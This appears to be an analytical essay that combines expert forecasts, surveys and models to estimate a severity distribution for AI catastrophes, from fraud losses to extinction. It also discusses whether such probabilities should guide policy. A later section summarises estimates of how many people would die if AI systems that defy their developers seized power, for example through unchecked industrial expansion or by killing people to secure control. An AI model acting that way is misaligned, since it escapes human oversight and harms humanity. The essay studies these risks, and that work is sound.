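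The financial threshold may also be easier to reach than it seems. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the median LEAP expert expects $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progresses slowly. At that rate, cumulative losses would pass $100 billion well within five years. AI accounts for only part of these losses, but five years of AI-enabled fraud, added together, could count as a "catastrophe" without any deaths.

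You can't add the probabilities of the 24 risks together, because the risks overlap. An AI system that helps somebody make a bioweapon, for example, belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the 18 risks at 10% or more were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be $1 - 0.9^{18}$, or 85%. If every catastrophe fell under all the headings, the chance would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one.

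The Delphi experts were also more pessimistic than LEAP's. The LEAP medians imply about a 16% chance by 2031 of any AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The Delphi experts put the chance from dangerous capabilities alone at 21.5%, with the same financial threshold but a threshold of 1 million deaths instead of 50. Part of the gap could come from harm to democracy or privacy, which LEAP's question left out, and from damage that builds up over many small events. But the Delphi experts may also have been more worried to begin with, since some nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than their peers.

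### A tenth of humanity

LEAP's highest threshold is a global catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity (about 820 million people today) within five years. The institute asked how likely this would be under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

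| Global catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are the median expert's answers. The risk under rapid progress is five times the risk under slow progress for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times for 2030. Both optimists and pessimists argued that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would get this large, and some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules first. If those forecasters are right, the exceedance curve drops steeply somewhere below 820 million deaths.

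The institute also asked about the risk of a global catastrophe from any cause, including war, disease and AI. With rapid AI progress, the median expert put that risk at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of it to AI. With slow progress, AI's share fell to about 30%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity. AI experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and superforecasters put it at 2.13%. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. Participants exchanged arguments for months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

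The tournament's experts gave a higher figure in 2022 than LEAP's experts gave in 2026 even for rapid progress, even though the tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT. The choice of participants may partly explain the difference. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of its superforecasters.

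The estimates are far lower over shorter periods. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament forecasts of a 0.01% to 0.35% chance that an AI disaster will kill 800 million people by 2030. LEAP's estimate of 0.08% for slow progress is within that range, and its 1% for rapid progress is about three times the upper end.

### Everyone

The tournament is especially useful because its participants forecast extinction separately from catastrophe. The AI experts put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Dividing these figures by each group's probability of an AI catastrophe gives the chance that such a catastrophe would kill everyone, which is one in four for the experts and a little over one in six for the superforecasters.

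Individual researchers have given much higher numbers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave the figure cited earlier, more than 10% within a decade, in September 2026 while endorsing a public warning by a fellow researcher, Jacob Coxon. He added that "the risk from present models is low", according to the news site Common Dreams, so his figure depends on AI becoming much more capable. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

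The most extreme estimate in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) is 70% within three years, attributed to Marcus Williams of OpenAI. This estimate applies only if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't coordinate a slowdown, so Williams's unconditional estimate could be far lower.

Irving, who put the chance that everyone dies at about 50%, says he is "not claiming precision". He uses the number to convey that several basic questions about AI safety are unresolved, and he expects them to remain so until it is too late to change course. He also thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, but this doesn't specify when the deaths would occur.

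A 0.38% chance of extinction means 31 million expected deaths, a 10% chance means 820 million and a 50% chance means 4.1 billion. Hubinger's figure is twice what the median LEAP expert gave for a much milder outcome, the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. But people who speak up after a public warning aren't a random sample of AI researchers, so averaging their numbers won't show what the field thinks.

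Larger surveys of researchers give a better picture of the field but less information about severity. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. According to the forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, their median estimate for extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction was about 5%. The question also covered permanent disempowerment, so the 5% can't be matched to a particular number of deaths.

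A team at University College London instead asked over 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes the answers as "a very different story" from the one about existential risk. The two surveys are compatible because a researcher who puts extinction at 5% could reasonably worry most about something already happening. Asking for the biggest worry mixes probability, severity and how soon the harm would come.

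Two surveys from later in 2026 asked about policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) found that a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in the pursuit of global AI leadership. Neither result adds a point to the exceedance curve, because neither gives a probability for a specific level of harm. For example, someone could favor slowing down because of a 1% chance of extinction or a 60% chance of mass unemployment.

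### One curve from many panels

These are the main figures in order of severity.

| Harm of at least | Period | Condition | Who answered | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion | By 2050 | None | LEAP public | 35% |
| | | | LEAP experts | 62% |
| | | | LEAP superforecasters | 70% |
| 1 million deaths, $100 billion or comparable | By 2030 | Business as usual, dangerous capabilities only | Delphi experts | 21.5% |
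| A tenth of humanity | By 2050 | Slow / rapid progress | LEAP experts | 1% / 5% |
| | By 2100 | Slow / rapid progress | LEAP experts | 2% / 10% |
| | By 2100 | None | 2022 AI experts | 12% |
| | | | 2022 superforecasters | 2.13% |
| Extinction | By 2100 | None | 2022 AI experts | 3% |
| | | | 2022 superforecasters | 0.38% |
| | Within a decade | None | Hubinger | Over 10% |
| | Not stated | Smarter-than-human AI | Irving | About 50% |

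The best pair of points for drawing a curve is LEAP's for 2050, because the same panel answered both questions for the same date. If a power law connects a probability $p_1$ at severity $x_1$ to a probability $p_2$ at severity $x_2$, its tail exponent is

$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(p_1/p_2)}{\ln(x_2/x_1)}.$$

With slow progress, the probability falls from 62% at 50 deaths to 1% at 820 million, so

$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(0.62/0.01)}{\ln(820{,}000{,}000/50)} = \frac{4.13}{16.61} \approx 0.25.$$

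With rapid progress, it falls only to 5%, and $\alpha$ is about 0.15. Both tails are much heavier than those of wars and epidemics. Each tenfold band of severity contributes between 5.6 and 7 times as much expected harm as the band below it, compared with two or three times for wars and epidemics.

To calculate how much each level of severity contributes to expected deaths, you also need a probability of extinction by 2050, which LEAP's medians don't include. You can estimate it by extending the same power law by another factor of ten, from 820 million deaths to 8.2 billion, or by using the 2022 AI experts' judgment that one catastrophe in four kills everyone. The next table shows both results, with percentages rounded.

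| | Slow, same power law | Slow, one in four | Rapid, same power law | Rapid, one in four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction by 2050 | 0.56% | 0.25% | 3.5% | 1.25% |
| Share of expected deaths from disasters killing 50 to 820 million | 4% | 6% | 2% | 4% |
| Share from 820 million to almost everyone | 20% | 44% | 13% | 46% |
| Share from extinction | 75% | 49% | 85% | 51% |
| **Expected deaths by 2050** | **62 million** | **42 million** | **341 million** | **203 million** |

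In all four columns, disasters that kill a tenth of humanity or more account for at least 94% of expected deaths. Experts consider an event that kills dozens or thousands of people more likely than not, but such events add very little to the total. Disasters killing between 50 and a million people contribute about 17,000 expected deaths with slow progress and 25,000 with rapid progress.

Extinction's share of expected deaths is much less certain, because it depends on how likely death tolls above 820 million are. The 2022 AI experts' ratio of one in four corresponds to an exponent of 0.6 for that last factor of ten, so they thought the curve gets steeper near the end. At that ratio, extinction and catastrophes with survivors contribute about equally to expected deaths. A policy that prevented only the catastrophes with survivors could then avert almost half of the expected deaths.

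### How much the join can bear

LEAP's two questions don't match exactly. The first counts damage as well as deaths from a single event, while the second counts only deaths, over five years. If half of the 62% came from events that met only the financial threshold, the chance of an event with 50 deaths would be 31%, and the exponents would fall to about 0.21 and 0.11, making the tail even heavier.

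The 62% also covers every possible pace of progress, while the 1% and 5% each assume a particular pace. A smaller disaster is presumably more likely when progress is faster. If the experts had said 80% for rapid progress and 45% for slow, the exponents would hardly change, at 0.17 and 0.23.

No plausible correction would move most of the expected harm to the small disasters. Every tenfold band would contribute equally only if $\alpha$ were 1 and the chance of losing a tenth of humanity by 2050 were about 1 in 26 million. The lowest tournament forecast that Saeri and colleagues cite, 0.01% by 2030, is more than 2,000 times higher than that. Someone who thinks that AI's ordinary accidents cause more expected deaths than its catastrophes therefore has to reject these panels' numbers altogether. Whether that is justified depends on how accurate such forecasts are.

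The total is much less certain than the shares, partly because it depends on how you combine people's answers. If nine forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and the tenth puts it at 50%, the median is 1% but the mean is 5.9%, so expected deaths are almost six times as high when calculated from the mean. LEAP's figures are medians and the Delphi study's are means, which may explain some of the difference between them.

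Medians from different questions may come from different people. The forecaster with the median answer about 50 deaths may have given one of the lowest probabilities of catastrophe, so perhaps nobody on the panel holds the pair of views that produced 0.15 or 0.25. When the institute calculated AI's share of all catastrophic risk, it avoided this problem by computing each forecaster's ratio first and then taking the median. Anyone with the individual answers could do the same for the tail exponent.

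The middle of the curve is even less certain. A power law can be drawn through any two points, so the fit is no evidence that the tail has that shape. If ordinary AI disasters instead followed a curve with $\alpha = 0.5$, similar to wars, then starting from 62% at 50 deaths, the chance of losing a tenth of humanity would be only about 0.015%. Nearly all of the experts' 1% or 5% would then have to come from a separate kind of disaster, such as AI systems escaping human control.

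The two shapes give similar probabilities at both ends of the severity range but not in the middle. With the single power law, the chance of a disaster killing at least a million people by 2050 is about 5% for slow progress and 14% for rapid progress. With the ordinary curve and a lump, it is about 1.4% and 5.4%. A lump also makes the first very large disaster more likely to be the worst, so there is less reason to hope that a terrible but survivable disaster would come first and prompt governments to act. Of these surveys, only the Delphi study has a threshold in the middle range, and its answers mix deaths with money and damage to democracy. A future panel could find out what its members believe by asking each of them about deaths alone, at thresholds of 50, 10,000, a million, 100 million and everyone, with the same date and the same assumptions about AI progress.

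## How can a severity distribution be built from causes and comparable cases?

The panels in the previous section gave only their final probabilities. Other researchers show how they derive their estimates. Some break a catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities, some look for past events that resemble the arrival of advanced AI, and some estimate how often one kind of attack would happen and how much harm it would do. A reader who disagrees can then change one assumption and see how the result changes.

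### Multiplying the steps to a catastrophe

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the best-known chain of steps in a 2022 report on AI systems that seek power. It has six steps and ends with an existential catastrophe, one that permanently destroys most of humanity's prospects, by 2070. Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened, so their product is the probability of the whole chain:

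$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(s_1)\,P(s_2 \mid s_1)\cdots P(s_6 \mid s_1,\dots,s_5).$$

Carlsmith's six estimates multiplied to about 5%, a figure Carlsmith later raised to about 10%.

For *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a contest essay, the health economist Bates used an adapted version of the chain to survey 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves experts. This version assumes that artificial general intelligence already exists, and it sets no deadline.

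| Step, given all the earlier ones | Average answer | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use such systems | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| AI that does what people intend is much harder to build than AI that only seems to | 72.8% | 70.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 44.2% |
| The AI gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 37.6% |
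| It permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 57.0% | 21.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 18.7% |

When Bates asked for the overall probability directly, the average answer was 23.2%, which is reasonably close to the product.

The other 81% includes dangerous outcomes. At the third step, 26.5 percentage points drop out because somebody *does* give the AI a catastrophic task. Another 16 points drop out at the fifth step, where the AI could do a lot of damage but doesn't permanently disempower humanity. Branches like these all count as "No AI catastrophe", although Bates points out that an AI deliberately set on ending humanity would kill most people anyway. To turn a chain like this into a severity distribution, you would need a death toll for each step where it can fail.

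### What uncertainty about the steps does

Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent steps, and you think each step's probability is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.01% if both are 1%, 0.5% if one is 1% and the other 50%, and 25% if both are 50%. The middle case can happen in two ways, so there are four equally likely cases. The median probability of catastrophe is 0.5% and the mean is 6.5%.

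Bates found the same lopsidedness in the survey. Bates simulated 5,000 futures, each time picking one person's answer to each of the six steps at random and multiplying the answers together. About half of the products were below 3%, while about one in twenty were 50% or higher. One low answer makes the product low, and high answers to the other steps can't raise it, because even multiplying by 100% leaves it unchanged. The essay's headline risk of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the products. This mean averages on a logarithmic scale, so very low values lower it sharply. Bates puts the ordinary mean at "perhaps around 15%".

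Bates concludes that "means are misleading" and that people who worry about AI systematically overestimate the risk. This is right about the typical simulated future but wrong about expected harm. If 10,000 worlds faced the two-step danger above, divided equally among the four cases, about 625 catastrophes would happen in the 2,500 worlds with a 25% risk and about 25 in all the others. The total is 650, or 6.5%, and somebody who doesn't know which world they live in should expect harm at that rate. If the catastrophe kills everyone, using the mean gives 533 million expected deaths, whereas using the median would give 41 million.

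Nor does multiplying average answers exaggerate the mean. For independent steps $X$ and $Y$,

$$E[XY] = E[X]\,E[Y],$$

so the spread of opinion about each step has no effect on the average product. Forecasters do sometimes use a geometric mean to pool several people's answers to one question, so that a single extreme answer doesn't dominate. This is a reasonable way to settle on a probability for each step. It is a poor way to average over possible worlds when some of them are very dangerous.

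The spread matters a great deal if you can find out which case holds before acting. Suppose a policy would remove the two-step danger completely, but its downsides are as bad as a 3% chance of the catastrophe. If you went by the median, you would reject the policy and live with a 6.5% risk. If you went by the mean, you would adopt it and accept downsides equivalent to a 3% risk. If research could first reveal the true probability, you would need the policy only in the 25% case. The expected loss would then fall from 3% to about 1%, a difference of about 160 million expected lives. Bates makes a similar recommendation, and thinks the most informative question is whether people could contain an AI that was trying to disempower them.

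Independence is a strong assumption. If the two steps in the example always had the same probability, either both 1% or both 50%, the mean would nearly double to 12.5%. Someone who expects AI to be hard to align may also expect it to be hard to contain, but drawing the two answers from different people removes that link. Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". The chain also covers only one AI system. If ten systems each carried an independent 1.6% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 15%.

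### Comparable cases

A forecaster can also start from how often similar events have happened. This requires choosing a reference class, a set of events to which the new one arguably belongs. The economist Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), collected several such classes for AI far more capable than people. They give starting probabilities of human extinction by 2070 that range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

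| Reference class | What it measures | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that die out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
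| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

For a population of 8.2 billion, the highest average implies about 550 million expected deaths and the lowest about 440,000, a more than 1,200-fold difference. The estimate therefore depends mostly on whether advanced AI is more like the arrival of humans among the mammoths or more like an asteroid. The first comparison reflects the worry that greater intelligence brings power over others, but people hunted large animals and took their land, and AI might have no reason to do either. The second covers threats that have no aims, and Freitas-Groff thinks something that acts on its own would probably do more damage.

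Even within a class, someone has to decide what to count. For inventions, Freitas-Groff used a standard formula for events that have never happened. If $n$ threatening inventions have come and gone without causing extinction, the estimate for the next one is

$$\frac{0.5}{n+1}.$$

Counting seven inventions gives about 6%, and counting 81 gives 0.6%, roughly the ends of the table's range. The 0.5 comes from the assumed starting point. Another common starting point, which treats every probability as equally likely, would give 11% for the same seven inventions. None of this is evidence about AI, and the historical record is also biased because nobody would be left to record an invention that had caused extinction.

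Critics call such arguments "reference-class tennis", because each side answers the other's comparison with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or a low figure. That seems a fair defense of using such comparisons modestly. The review makes it hard to dismiss extinction by AI as fanciful, and most of its reference classes don't support a probability above 50%, but it can't settle whether the right figure is 0.01% or 5%.

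The same comparisons suggest that AI would take control of 5% to 60% of the resources people now control. These figures are mostly far higher than those for extinction, so on this evidence a large loss of power is much more likely than extinction.

### Frequency and severity along one pathway

For misuse of AI, researchers can estimate more of the parts separately. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, written at the research organization SaferAI, multiply how often a sequence of events starts, the probability that it runs to completion, and the harm it then does. To get a severity distribution, you would keep the whole range of harm and add up the pathways. If pathway $i$ starts $f_i$ times a year, succeeds with probability $p_i$ and does harm $D_i$, the expected number of events per year with harm of at least $x$ is

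$$\lambda(x) = \sum_i f_i\,p_i\,P(D_i \ge x).$$

When $\lambda(x)$ is small, it is almost equal to the yearly exceedance probability.

Epidemics that people cause, by accident or on purpose, are the best-studied pathway to mass death. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the chance that such an epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, reports these medians for the experts:

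| Condition | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards require AI companies to keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against tricks that bypass their restrictions. They also require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. By the experts' figures, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase.

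Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The 0.3% estimate was therefore already out of date, and the experts' own answers suggest a figure closer to 1.5%. But after a later randomized trial measured how much language models helped people with laboratory work, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The superforecasters had predicted the trial's results better than the biosecurity and virology experts had.

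*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates a death toll, rather than just the probability of passing 100,000 deaths, for attacks by a lone individual or a very small group. The model has six parameters: how many people there are of each relevant type, what share have the skills, what share would be stopped, what share would try, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. Righetti then considers AI that gives the necessary laboratory skills to an extra tenth of science and engineering graduates and helps with planning.

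| Lone attacks, per year | Before | With the AI capabilities, no new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic (90% range) | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths (90% range) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Reviewers' median chance | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Reviewers' median for expected deaths | 2,000 | 8,000 |

The reviewers were six subject experts and five superforecasters. Their rough agreement with Righetti is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be, because they had read the report and were adjusting its parameters. The report isn't independent of the epidemic study either, since Righetti worked on both.

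The 14,000 is the middle of a range of possible answers, so it has the same problem as the 0.5% in the two-step example. A log-normal curve with that middle and that spread would have a mean of nearly 60,000 deaths a year. The higher figure is the right one to compare with the cost of a safeguard, and it comes mostly from the possibility that several parameters are worse than Righetti thinks.

Righetti's model also helps fill the gap the panels left in the middle of the severity curve. In the model, an epidemic kills between 100,000 and 10 million people, with 2.5 million as the central figure. If one epidemic in 20 exceeded the top of that range, the yearly chance of a lone attack killing more than 10 million people would be about 0.05%. This pathway adds hardly anything to the curve at 820 million deaths. State attacks and pathogens worse than those in the model would need separate estimates.

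### Cyberattacks, measured in money

Researchers know more about the frequency of cyberattacks, and they usually measure the harm in dollars. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) studies malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy or lock data. It estimates that in 2017 the WannaCry worm did about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Modest changes could have raised the damage from either to around $100 billion.

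Halstead and Righetti then asked respondents what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop the rare and powerful exploits that such worms need. The median respondent's probability of at least one $10 billion attack in 2026 roughly tripled, and total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The researchers' own model, which counts only the first major attack, estimates that expected damage would rise by $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round of the survey, and the researchers ask readers to trust no more than the order of magnitude.

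As with the virology test, the respondents expected the capability too late. The median expert said 2031 and the median superforecaster said 2029, but they answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look conservative. Such a mistake invalidates a forecast of the risk in a given calendar year, but not a forecast of the risk if AI has a given capability.

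Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. They estimated the risk of each by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. Nine human experts supplied the estimates for the model of ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other models, the team mostly used estimates from a language model prompted to act as five different experts.

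In seven of the nine, the AI of late 2025 raised expected damage above a baseline in which attackers made little or no use of AI. It lowered expected damage for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder the attackers. But the simulated experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the mean, so some of the apparent fall in risk came from how the experts expressed their uncertainty.

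The human experts' answers had much heavier tails, with damage below the mean in at least three-quarters of the simulations. Their estimated increase in risk was also far larger than the language model's, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues drew all the parameters for each simulation from the same expert, which avoids one of the weaknesses in Bates's method. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, which is sensible when the result depends this much on the source of the estimates.

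### How many people would die if AI took over?

Carlsmith's chain ends in disempowerment, which needn't kill anyone. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates how deadly a takeover would be. He guesses that if AI systems that badly defy their developers' intentions seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die in expectation, and the chance of extinction would be about 25%.

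Most of those deaths would result from industrial expansion. An AI with no interest in human survival might build factories and power plants until the planet was uninhabitable. But sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and take up well under a billionth of the resources eventually available to the AI, so even a very slight preference for keeping people alive could be enough to save them. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance of such a preference, either because the AI cares a little or because another powerful party, perhaps an alien civilization, would reward it for sparing people. Greenblatt also estimates a 20% chance that the preference wouldn't be enough, for example because several AI systems were racing one another. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives roughly a 70% chance that people survive the expansion for this reason. After further adjustments, Greenblatt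 puts the chance of extinction from industrial expansion at 15%.

People could also die in the takeover itself, since killing them might make it easier to win or keep power. If industry doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. An AI that actively wanted people dead adds a 4% chance of extinction. Putting the causes together gives a 25% chance that everyone dies, and in the other 75% of cases an average loss of about 35% of the population:

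$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51.$$

These deaths don't all belong in a table of deaths by 2050, because Greenblatt counts an extinction that happens up to 300 years after the takeover, and counts a person as dead if the AI drastically alters their mind without consent.

One reader commented below the post that an AI had at most a 10–15% chance of caring even a little about people, because developers who could instill that much concern would probably have prevented the takeover. With that figure in Greenblatt's calculation, the chance that a slight preference saves people falls from about 70% to around 10%, and almost every takeover would kill nearly everyone. The estimate of 50% therefore depends heavily on a judgment about AI motives, and neither side has much evidence for its view.

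In a 2026 reply, John Clark Levin objects to the shape of the distribution. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, so the AI would either lose early or have a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids hold losses down until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. Levin also compares takeover to airliner accidents. Most of these kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Levin says the comparison is loose, since passengers share one crash and humanity is spread across a planet, but the point about defenses failing all at once doesn't depend on it.

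Levin gives a 63% chance that superintelligent AI kills less than 1% of people, 8% that it kills between 1% and 99%, and 29% that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny captive population. These figures cover futures with and without a takeover. Given a takeover, Levin expects about 89% of people to die. Assuming that every takeover kills more than 1% of people gives almost exactly that number, so Levin's estimate leaves little probability for the bloodless takeovers that Greenblatt takes seriously.

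If the chance of a takeover were 5%, in line with Carlsmith's first estimate, Greenblatt's figures would give a 1.25% chance of extinction and 205 million expected deaths. Levin's 89% would give 365 million. Both writers say the disagreement shouldn't change what most people do about AI. For expected deaths that seems right, because their figures differ less than twofold, while estimates of the chance of takeover differ far more. The disagreement matters more for a policy meant to help survivors, because Levin's distribution gives little probability to disasters that kill a large part of humanity but not everyone.

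### What incident records can show

Several organizations keep lists of harms that AI has caused. The AI Incident Database (2026) added incidents numbered 1471 to 1618 between May and July 2026, including impersonation, deceptive images and disputes over automated pricing and layoffs. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* rates the severity of incidents in that database from 1 to 5 for ten types of harm. These records are good evidence that particular harms happen, but much weaker evidence of how often, because reporting is voluntary.

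*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six filters between a harm and an incident database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognize that AI caused it, record it and report it, and then the report has to be picked up by the database and accepted as within its scope. If each filter let through half of the incidents that reached it, the database would contain one in 64. According to the same paper, sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking consumers are likely to get in, but slow harms to people in remote places are not. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) adds that two of the main databases define an incident as a single event, so harm that builds up over years rarely appears.

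Uneven reporting distorts the tail exponent as well as the total. Suppose that for every AI incident that kills at least 1,000 people, 1,000 incidents kill at least one. The exponent $\alpha$ is then 1. If the database records all of the large incidents but only a tenth of the small ones, the ratio falls to 100 to 1 and $\alpha$ appears to be 0.67, which makes the tail look heavier than it is. Missing slow, widespread harms could make the tail look lighter than it is.

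Extending such a record to extinction is harder still. Freitas-Groff tried it by fitting several curves to the most serious AI incidents, which produced the 0–0.1% in the table of reference classes. He called the fit "tenuous and poor". Cyberattacks have a longer history, but those so far also fall far short of catastrophe. A catastrophic attack on the US power grid would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week, according to a report by Matthew van der Merwe on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page. That is about 10,000 times the disruption of any grid cyberattack so far.

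A database is less likely to miss the largest disasters than smaller ones, so their absence is some evidence of how likely they are. In the four years since the release of ChatGPT, no AI disaster has killed a million people. If the yearly chance of one had been 50%, the probability of four years without one would have been only 6%. At 10% a year it would have been 66%, and at 1% a year, 96%. The record is therefore strong evidence against a yearly chance of 50%, but very little evidence against 10% or 1%. It also comes from systems much less capable than the ones that worry most forecasters.

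## Are these probabilities good enough to guide policy?

Superforecasters put the chance of extinction by AI at 0.38%, while Irving puts it at about 50%, and we can't tell from AI's past harms who is closer. A government weighing a costly policy has to decide whether and how to use such estimates.

### The case for ignoring the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) recommend that option. They say a forecaster can try to convince a skeptic by counting similar past events, by deriving the probability from a trusted theory, or by pointing to a record of good judgment. They argue that all three methods fail for extinction by AI.

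Car insurers can count past accidents. Choosing a different set of accidents might change an insurer's estimate by 20%, which is good enough for setting premiums. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these can be used to predict whether somebody will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Freitas-Groff's comparisons partly support this objection, since they imply expected deaths that differ more than 1,200-fold.

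Astronomers can use theory to estimate how often large asteroids hit Earth from the thousands of small impacts they have observed. Data from nuclear weapons tests also help researchers calculate how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin global agriculture. But the danger from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a trusted model of either.

The remaining basis for these probabilities is judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation, such as the idea that an AI might accidentally wipe us out by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

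A company can act on a hunch, but Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They expect restrictions on AI development to increase existential risk and want governments to reject them.

One reader commented below the essay that if nobody knows how large the risk is, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it either. The reader agreed that policies should do some good if the risk is low, but asked whether they shouldn't also do some good if it is high. It seems they should. Requiring a policy to do good even if the risk is negligible means judging it by the lowest estimate anyone has offered, and any safeguard whose only benefit is preventing a catastrophe will fail that test.

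Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom, so they discuss why forecasts might be too high and leave out why they might be too low. That principle is defensible, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small. An official who rejects a safeguard on these grounds still accepts whatever risk there is.

Defenders of forecasting add that the alternative to bad numbers is usually vague words. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* cites research in which people assigned numbers to phrases about probability. For the word "possible", the middle half of the answers spanned as much as 43 percentage points. Numbers also make inconsistencies easier to spot. Suppose you put the probability of extinction at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the power grid. Those figures are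 consistent only if you think such an attack has at most a 0.1% chance of happening. If you think it is more likely than that, your original figure was too low.

Forecasts can be useful for unusual events too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021 and reached 70% on February 11, 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. But people forecasting extinction get much less feedback than those forecasters, who had fresh news every day and learned the outcome within weeks.

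### Can a track record show whom to trust?

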